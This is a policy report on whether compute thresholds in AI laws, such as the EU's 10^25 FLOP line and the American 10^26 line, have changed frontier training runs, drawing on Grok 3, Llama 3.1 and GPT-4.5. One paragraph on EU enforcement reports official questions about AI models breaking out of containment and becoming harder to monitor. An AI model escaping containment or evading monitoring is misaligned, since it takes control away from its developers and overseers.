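# Whether training-compute thresholds in AI laws have changed frontier training decisions

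## What compute thresholds are and how a changed training decision would show

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model carries risk, or places duties on the company that trained it. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, used 10^26, ten times as much. South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the higher figure.

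A legal compute threshold gives a developer a reason to train a smaller model or arrange the training differently. But developers may also do this because chips are scarce, large runs are expensive, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of less compute. Separating the law's effect from these other causes takes some arithmetic and careful use of evidence.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text that engineers have cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about four more. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore give this rule of thumb:

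training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good example because Meta published both numbers. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, report 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European line, but Meta would have had to make the run about 2.6 times larger to reach the 10^26 line. The rule leaves out some of the computation a model does on long texts, but when Erben and colleagues recalculated the Llama figure in detail, they got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of only about 6%.

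Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network to process each token, so only those active parameters go into the formula. A model can therefore have a very large parameter count but fairly modest training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention of using only active parameters in its compute estimates.

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the machines:

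training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60% for language models according to Erben and colleagues. They put Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B at 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. If utilisation is 40%, the cluster passes 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days, reaches Llama's total after about 67, and would need almost six months to reach 10^26. Large runs usually last two to four months, so on these figures the size of its cluster was enough to keep Meta under 10^26, with or without a legal threshold. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, which Elon Musk's xAI had by July 2024, would reach 10^26 in about a month.

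The two methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) lets companies use either method and asks for accuracy within 30% of the figure they report. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Outsiders' estimates are rougher still, so they cannot show whether a model close to a threshold is above or below it. Estimates also need to include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the EU and the American states count along with the original run.

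### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators who want to examine dangerous models before release need a measure they can use by then. Capability tests require a trained model, and user numbers come even later. Training compute can be calculated from the planned design and data, and companies do this before training anyway because so much money depends on it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, makes this a large part of its case. It adds that compute is expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms, and that an outside party such as a cloud provider can check the amount used without seeing the model's design.

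Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a regularity called a scaling law. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. These links are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, then choose safety measures based on later testing. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission similarly considers compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the best approach for now.

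Heim and Koessler also expect compute thresholds to be hard to get around, because a company that uses less compute with the same methods ends up with a weaker model. If they are right, companies that compete on capability should rarely cap their training compute to stay below a threshold.

The weak point is the phrase "with the same methods", because methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 about two and a half years later. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than evasion, which seems fair, but it makes evasion harder to detect. When a company trains below a threshold, it is hard to tell from outside whether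 it improved its methods in order to stay below it or would have improved them anyway.

### The laws and their dates

Law firms have summarised the newer statutes: Morrison Foerster (2025) for California, Davis Polk for New York, Latham & Watkins for Illinois and Cooley (2026) for South Korea. With the two older measures, the lines are these:

| Law | Line (FLOP) | In force | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
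| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, security |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Published safety information, incident reports |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | January 2026 | Risk management, user protection |
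| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | Filed disclosures, published risk documents, incident reports |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit |

The American thresholds have a common origin. The law firm McDermott, in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, traces the Illinois figure to the 2023 executive order. New York's lawmakers at first added a second condition, more than $100 million in computing costs, but dropped it to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). For most of 2025, no 10^26 threshold was in force in the United States, though developers knew by the autumn that California's was coming. If the threshold alone kept training runs smaller, runs planned in that gap should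 differ from those planned while one was in force.

A company's duties can depend on more than how much compute it used in training. In Europe, the Commission can classify a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above that threshold can contest the presumption that it poses such a risk. South Korea applies its duties only to systems that also meet several other criteria, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and the government has promised at least a year without fines, according to Yoo (2026). The American states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

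### What a developer can do about a line

A developer that wants to avoid the duties can cap a run by planning or stopping it so that its total compute stays under the threshold. It can split the run among several models or companies so that no single total crosses the threshold. Or it can relocate, either by training in another country or by keeping the finished model off the market where the law applies.

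Other responses leave training unchanged. A developer can withhold its compute figures so that outsiders can't tell whether a model is above the threshold. It can lobby to have the threshold raised or removed. It can also train the model it had already planned, then either comply with the law or risk not complying. Lobbying shows that a company cares about a threshold, but not that the threshold changed any of its training runs.

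Erben and colleagues foresaw subtler responses. If regulators review the threshold on a fixed schedule, companies may time their development around the reviews or disclose information selectively to influence the new threshold. If regulators counted only the largest model, a developer could also "hide" operations by combining it with many slightly smaller ones. Erben and colleagues had no evidence in 2025 that this was becoming common.

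### When capping would pay

Suppose a company would, with no law in the way, train a model with an amount of compute C, and a threshold T lies below C. Capping pays if

(profit from the model at C) − (profit from the model at T) < (cost of being over the line)

where profit already allows for the cost of training. The left side depends heavily on how far C lies above T. A company picks C because it expects the best return there, and close to the best point a small change costs little. A developer that planned 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could trim the run to 10^25 and hardly notice. One that planned 5 × 10^25 would have to give up four-fifths of its compute. Training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year, so for a leading company that would be like going back about a year.

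The available estimates of compliance costs are small. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. These figures deserve some caution, because The Future Society, a non-profit, was arguing for stricter rules at the time and worked from the European Parliament's draft rather than the final Act. Still, even the upper figure comes to only about $1.3 million on a $100 million project, and avoiding a cost several times larger would not make it worthwhile for a leading developer to fall a year behind.

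Estimates of the compute's cost depend on what they include. Heim and Koessler estimate $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, counting only chip rental for the final run at a price they call optimistic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, starts from almost the same sums in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* and adds 50% for bugs and failed attempts, for totals of about $10 million and $104 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a figure of tens of millions of euros for a run at the EU threshold.

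These prices fall over time. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar roughly every two years, while the cost of writing a safety framework or hiring someone to run evaluations does not fall nearly as fast. So for a small developer near 10^25 operations, compliance is likely to take up a growing share of a model's budget. Much of the compliance cost is also a one-time expense, so a company that already has one model over the threshold has most of the staff and procedures in place and saves less by keeping the next one under. It still saves something, because duties such as California's published reports apply to each new model above the threshold.

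Companies may also want to stay below a threshold because they dislike publishing their risk assessments or fear a delay to a launch. Fines in the EU can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Crossing a threshold does not itself incur a fine, but a company that is unsure what the rules require may still see crossing as a risk. Even so, capping is most likely to be found among developers who planned to train slightly above a threshold, especially if the model would have been their first one covered. More of these developers are near the European threshold than the American one. A company that can afford 10^26 FLOP is usually big enough that the paperwork is a minor expense.

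### Telling a legal reason from the others

The best evidence is a public statement, internal document, testimony, or filing in which a developer gives the threshold as a reason for the size of a training run. Even this evidence needs some care, because a company campaigning against a law has an interest in saying that the law holds it back, and a company under investigation has an interest in denying it.

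A law's compute threshold can have changed a training run only if the developer knew of it or expected it when committing chips to the run, often months before release. In the EU, developers could have responded over a long period. Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and duties began in August 2025 and fines in August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which gives developers more reason to release early than to train with less compute.

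Where there are many models, one can also look for bunching, an unusual cluster just on the favourable side of a legal threshold. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes just below a tax threshold. Bunching is harder to detect in training compute because many compute figures are outsiders' estimates that could be off by a factor of two, whereas incomes come from tax returns. Errors of that size would spread out a sharp cluster. For example, a developer that deliberately stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might appear in a database at 1.5 × 10^25.

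A company might also stay below a threshold because it has too few chips for a larger run, or because it has found that its money is better spent on post-training (the later stages that shape how a model behaves and reasons). In either case, the law isn't needed to explain the choice. A convincing case of capping would be a run that stopped short of a threshold even though the company had the chips and budget to continue and good reason to think a bigger model would be worth more.

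Llama 3.1 405B was released in July 2024, while the US executive order was in force, and its training compute was below the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Nothing suggests that the order kept it there. The run ended far below the threshold, the cluster would have needed almost six months to reach it, and Meta's Llama Team describes the model as about the right size for its training budget. Meta also used nearly four times the European threshold, which negotiators had agreed on seven months before the release.

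Most developers publish much less than this, which limits what anyone can conclude from finding no sign of an effect. Erben and colleagues observe that developers rarely report training compute. Among the makers of the new reasoning models, they found that only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods or how it divided its compute. What companies tell the Commission stays confidential. If a developer quietly cut a training run to stay below a threshold, the public record would probably look the same as for any other fairly small run: a model, some benchmark scores, and no compute figure.

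If capped training runs rarely come to light, the absence of reports is only weak evidence that no developer has capped one. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that some developer has capped a run, and expects a 20% chance that a capped run would come to light. If none does, the probability of capping should fall only to about 44%. If the chance of discovery were 90%, it should fall to about 9%. Public compute figures well above a threshold are much better evidence, because they rule out capping at that threshold for the run in question.

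## The 2023 US executive order and the first runs above 10^26

President Biden introduced the figure of 10^26 operations into American law when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government if they planned a training run above that size, but it didn't limit the size of runs or require permission to start one. At least one company, Elon Musk's xAI, went above 10^26 while the order was in force, with its model Grok 3.

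### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or had shown that it intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

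Each company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), how those holders secured them, and the results of any red-teaming (testing a model by trying to get it to do dangerous things) it had done. This part of the order did not require companies to run such tests.

The secretary was supposed to define which models the duty covered. Until then, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Anyone who had or acquired a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of that size could reach the 10^26 threshold in roughly a month.

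The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used it to send a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make the reporting regular. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter of any run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions from the bureau. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would have counted as training. The draft also covered foreign branches of American companies, so a US developer could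 not have avoided it just by training at an overseas branch. The bureau had not finalised the rule when the order ended.

### What companies reported

Companies did send reports, but almost nothing about them is public. In January 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* said that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share safety test results and report large computing clusters. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* said that by the order's first anniversary these companies had told the department about their red-team results, clusters and plans to train powerful models. The department named no companies and gave no figures, and the Defense Production Act kept the companies' answers confidential.

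The mention of plans is interesting because hardly any finished model was large enough to count. The bureau wrote in its draft rule that the 10^26 threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster threshold. That range is oddly wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though confidentiality may explain it.

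Some companies may have told the government in advance that they meant to go above 10^26, but the survey may have asked about smaller models too. *AI tech giants will have to report training and safety tests* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model"; she did not mention a threshold.

None of these official statements describes a company that changed its training plans. Critics of the reporting requirement had more reason to cite such a case, and they could have done so when commenting on the draft rule. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained that quarterly reports were too frequent and that the bureau had vastly underestimated the hours reporting would take. It asked for stronger protection of company secrets and consistent guidance on measuring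 compute, but did not claim that any member would train a smaller model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also objected to the burden of quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.

Omaar (2024) came closest to predicting an effect on development. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar warned that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects and hinder innovation, and might miss strong models that used less compute.

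The debate in Congress was mostly about legal authority. At a House hearing, one member objected that the order used emergency powers to make developers notify the government if they were "even considering developing new AI systems". In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte pressed Raimondo on the same point, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024).

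A trade association would probably not disclose its members' training plans in a public comment, so the lack of examples proves little. Still, an example of a company that had trained less because of the rule would have been a much stronger argument against it than a complaint about paperwork.

### Grok 3

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the training compute of AI models from public information. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, Epoch AI, 2025). Epoch AI's table of large models lists its training compute as 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the estimate "high-precision". The estimate is based on the training time, the available hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk. Those statements need some care because Epoch AI warns, in its work on Grok 4, a later model,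 that xAI's public statements are often vague.

Other figures give a rough check. Musk announced that Grok 3's pretraining had used ten times as much compute as Grok 2, as Shilov reported in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25, which would make Grok 3's pretraining about 3 × 10^26. The event notes *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights* report that xAI gave a range of 10 to 15 times the previous generation at the launch. That range implies 3 to 4.5 × 10^26.

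One can also estimate the training compute from the hardware. xAI trained the model on Colossus, its cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. If these chips had run at 40% utilisation from the beginning of September 2024 to early January 2025, they would have performed about 4.3 × 10^26 operations.

All of these figures depend partly on what xAI chose to say, so they are not independent. But the lowest is three times the order's threshold, so Grok 3 would still be above 10^26 even if that figure were twice the true value.

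The dates matter as much as the size, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before xAI released the model.

| Date | The order | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs it | |
| 26 January 2024 | Commerce sends its compulsory survey | |
| Mid-2024 | In force | Musk says the model will train on 100,000 H100s |
| 2 September 2024 | In force | Colossus has about 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power |
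| 11 September 2024 | Commerce publishes its draft reporting rule | |
| Early January 2025 | In force | xAI finishes pretraining |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes it | |
| February 2025 | | xAI releases the model |

Musk announced the plan to train Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s before Grok 2 was out, as Wccftech reported at the time in *Elon Musk’s xAI Using 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs To Train Grok 3*. According to the launch notes, xAI took 122 days to get the cluster, Colossus, running. Some accounts date the full cluster to July 2024, while Epoch AI dates it to 2 September. Either way, xAI planned the run, built the cluster and finished pretraining while the executive order applied.

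The run probably passed 10^26 operations in the autumn. If pretraining took 3 × 10^26 operations, the low figure, and ended around 5 January, then at 40% utilisation it would have begun around 10 October and passed 10^26 around 8 November. If it began on the date Epoch AI gives for the full cluster, it would have passed 10^26 at the start of October. xAI could hardly have been relying on Trump to revoke the order, since it had committed to the cluster months before the November election.

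Colossus was also very close to the order's line for clusters. Its 100,000 H100s had a combined peak of about 10^20 operations per second. Whether that was over or under the line depends on whether one counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations, because the chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The closeness may not be bunching, since 100,000 is also a round number and xAI did not intend to stop there. Shilov reported, while the order was still in force, that xAI would expand Colossus to 200,000 chips. By Epoch AI's dates, it had done so by 17 February 2025.

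So xAI should have reported the planned run, and very likely the cluster too. Whether it did is not public, and xAI has made no known statement about the order's threshold. It may never have had to report safety test results for the finished version, because it was still improving the model after pretraining ended and the order was revoked weeks before the release.

### How much the crossing shows

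xAI trained Grok 3 with more than 10^26 operations while the order was in force, so American developers did not all treat the threshold as a ceiling. To stay below it, xAI would have had to use almost four-fifths less compute than Epoch AI estimates it did, and stop training after about a month on a cluster it had built for that purpose.

The order gave companies little reason to stay below its threshold, so the runs above it don't show that compute thresholds have no effect on training decisions. The bureau estimated that its draft rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. CCIA divided this among 15 companies, which gives 333 hours each, and argued that the real number would be far higher. If it were ten times higher and each hour cost $300, each company would pay about $1 million a year, or 1.4% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the chips in a 10^26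 run. For a run the size of Grok 3, at the same price per operation, the share would be about 0.3%. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* similarly called compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of developing large models.

A company might also have stayed under the threshold because it worried about leaks or expected the government to follow the reports with stricter rules. Both worries are plausible, and CCIA raised the risk of leaks, but they would have to be very strong to make a company give up most of a planned run.

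The order also had few opportunities to change training decisions. It lasted less than 15 months, and Grok 3 is the only model known to have exceeded the 10^26 threshold in that time. Most developers were too far below the threshold for the order to affect their decisions, as a company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 would have been.

There is no sign that the order slowed the growth of training compute at the frontier as a whole. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used in the largest runs has grown by about 4.6 times a year. On that trend, the largest model 14 months later should have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 3 used at least that much.

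This comparison relies on a single company, and others moved more slowly. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok 3, at 6.4 × 10^25, only about three times its estimate for GPT-4 from March 2023. The estimate is rough enough that the true figure might be above 10^26. If it is about right, the order is a poor explanation for why OpenAI stayed below the line, because a developer that only wanted to avoid a report could have used 50% more compute and remained below it. The table also doesn't show a cluster of models just under the line. GPT-4.5 has the highest estimate below 10^26, although several other models in the table have no numerical estimate.

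The reporting order most likely changed no frontier training run. This was to be expected because the order was easy to comply with, and it is only weak evidence about the effects of laws that require more.

### The export rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration attached a heavier duty, export licensing, to the same 10^26 threshold. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department published on 15 January 2025, required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. The threshold for weights was 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025).

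The control applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Its compute threshold could also rise because, according to the National Law Review, the rule exempted any model trained with less compute than the most advanced model with published weights. For example, if a company had released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that level would not have needed a licence.

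This rule gave developers a stronger reason to care about 10^26 than the reporting order did. A company that wants to run its model in data centres abroad has to send the weights there, and the government can refuse or delay the licence to do so. A developer could have avoided the control by training a smaller model or by publishing the weights.

The rule imposing this duty took effect on 13 January 2025, with a main compliance date of 15 May, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. But on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. It also told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance on Huawei ICs*.

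The formal repeal has been much slower. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 to rescind parts of the framework, then withdrew it in March. The control was therefore still in the regulations more than a year after publication.

The framework is unlikely to have changed a training run. xAI had finished pretraining Grok 3 before the rule came out, and other developers had only four months in which they could expect to need a licence. A company might have adjusted a run it was planning in early 2025, but no example is publicly known.

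The next federal order on frontier models, which Trump signed in June 2026, instead relies on voluntary cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Since 2025, the active US legal duties tied to the 10^26 threshold have come from the states.

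## The EU AI Act's 10^25 line and the largest developers

The European Union's compute threshold is ten times lower than the American one, and crossing it triggers much more than a reporting duty. The developer has to test its model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If a legal threshold has held back a leading developer, it is most likely the European one.

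Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all trained models well above 10^25 FLOP before these duties began in August 2025. Most of the large American developers have also signed the EU's code of practice, which covers such models. These companies have visibly changed how they document their models and deal with the regulator, but there is no visible change in how much compute they use.

### From a planned run to a regulated model

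The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Every provider in the EU market must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", adds safety duties. Under *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In 2024 the European Commission thought only a handful of companies were developing such models.

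The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a company should estimate a model's total compute before its large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the company calculated it. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep tracking compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is likely to. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

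Developers need to keep tracking training compute after release because the total can grow. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and later spends another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is then 1.1 × 10^25, and the duties apply even if customers have been using the model for months. The European Commission treats all versions that a company develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, so a new product name does not restart the count. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore have to limit its later training as well as the original run.

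The total also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission expects it to count the compute for all 100. The company can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out the training of the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. This could matter to a developer close to the threshold, because distillation can make a small model more capable without adding the large model's training to its total.

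### Contesting the label, and getting it below the line

A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the upper tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, the company can send its arguments with the notification. It has to prove its case, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will consider what the model can do and how far its compute exceeds the threshold, but will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a dangerous model safe. The duties apply while the Commission decides, and end if it agrees with the company.

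This gives a developer slightly above the threshold an alternative to capping training compute. The alternative should become more useful over time because the European Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve. By 2026, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, which was more than a year old. Unless the model's methods were exceptionally good, its developer could plausibly argue that it was not among the most advanced models.

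Keeping training compute below 10^25 does not guarantee that a model will escape the duties, because the Commission can still designate it if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the upper tier. *EU AI Act*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists some of the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the number of registered users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert. A company that disagrees with the decision must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

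A developer that found a way to match the frontier with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could thus still face every duty, but only if the European Commission designated its model. The Commission's FAQ on the Act confirms that providers below the threshold otherwise need not notify it or follow the safety rules, so capping compute does spare a developer these duties, at least until designation.

### What a developer has to do above the line

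Article 55 contains the extra duties. According to the European Commission's summary, a provider must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission department that enforces these rules), and secure the model and the machines that hold it. None of these duties limits the size of a training run or requires the developer to get permission before starting one.

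Some of the Act's obligations apply during training. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run, and expects providers to manage risks and security throughout. A developer might need to protect its training cluster better or test a model earlier than planned. Either would change how the run is conducted and perhaps its cost, but not necessarily the number of operations.

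Crossing the 10^25 line adds more documentation duties for a company that releases its weights under an open-source licence than for a developer of closed models. Below the line, the open-source company can avoid several of these duties if it meets the Act's conditions. Above it, the European Commission requires the company to meet all the obligations that apply to closed models.

The maximum fine is largest, relative to turnover, for small developers. For any company with a worldwide turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million rather than 3% of turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can follow an intentional or negligent breach, or an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. A company that stays under 10^25 avoids the risk of fines tied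 to the extra duties, but it can still be fined over its copyright policy or documentation.

### When the duties began

When the duties began on 2 August 2025, the European Commission expected any company already training or planning a model above the threshold to notify it within two weeks. In its FAQ, the Commission promised to treat companies as acting in good faith if they had signed the code of practice but could not yet carry out all of it.

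On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, request safety measures or a recall, and impose fines. An amendment to the Act that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change when the duties for general-purpose models or their enforcement began, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

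Providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission says they do not have to retrain those models or make them unlearn data where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Since every version from one pretraining run counts as the same model, the Commission accepts that a version released today may also have until 2027. Outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell which releases qualify.

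The rules do give companies an incentive to keep post-training an old base instead of pretraining a new one, because this could postpone their duties for a model. The incentive is fairly small, since the duties would still apply to any newer model the company had released above the threshold, and they will apply to the old one by August 2027. Reusing a base also saves the cost of another large run, so a company that did this would not have needed a legal reason.

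### Enforcement since August 2026

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that the New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit two months later. The same newsletter reported a complaint from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

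The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. By the time it sent the requests, the office expected companies to have checked which tier they were in, drafted their documents, appointed a representative and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

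The Commission later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped control. According to its 25 November notice, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these questions concerned the size of training runs.

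All formal actions known by early December 2026 are requests for information. In November, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament published an open letter urging the EU to go further where necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. According to Uuk, they also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use.

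If the Commission cannot easily verify a compute figure, a company that wants to avoid the duties has less reason to train a smaller model, because it could report a low number instead. It would risk a fine but keep the more capable model. Honest companies can save effort with less risk by following the code of practice.

### Who signed the code

The code is a set of voluntary commitments that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to companies with systemic-risk models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

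*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. No leading Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, appears on the list.

Four of these companies had trained a model above 10^25 before the duties began. The figure for Meta comes from the company's own numbers and the others are Epoch AI's estimates:

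| Developer | Code of practice | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cut needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 80% |
| OpenAI | Signed | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 84% |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 98% |
| Meta | Declined | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 74% |

The European Commission lets companies sign up to the safety commitments without having a systemic-risk model, and many of the 21 signatories are small, so a signature does not prove that a company has a model above the threshold. The absence of Chinese developers does not show that they stayed below it, either. They may have smaller models, or they may prefer to show compliance in another way.

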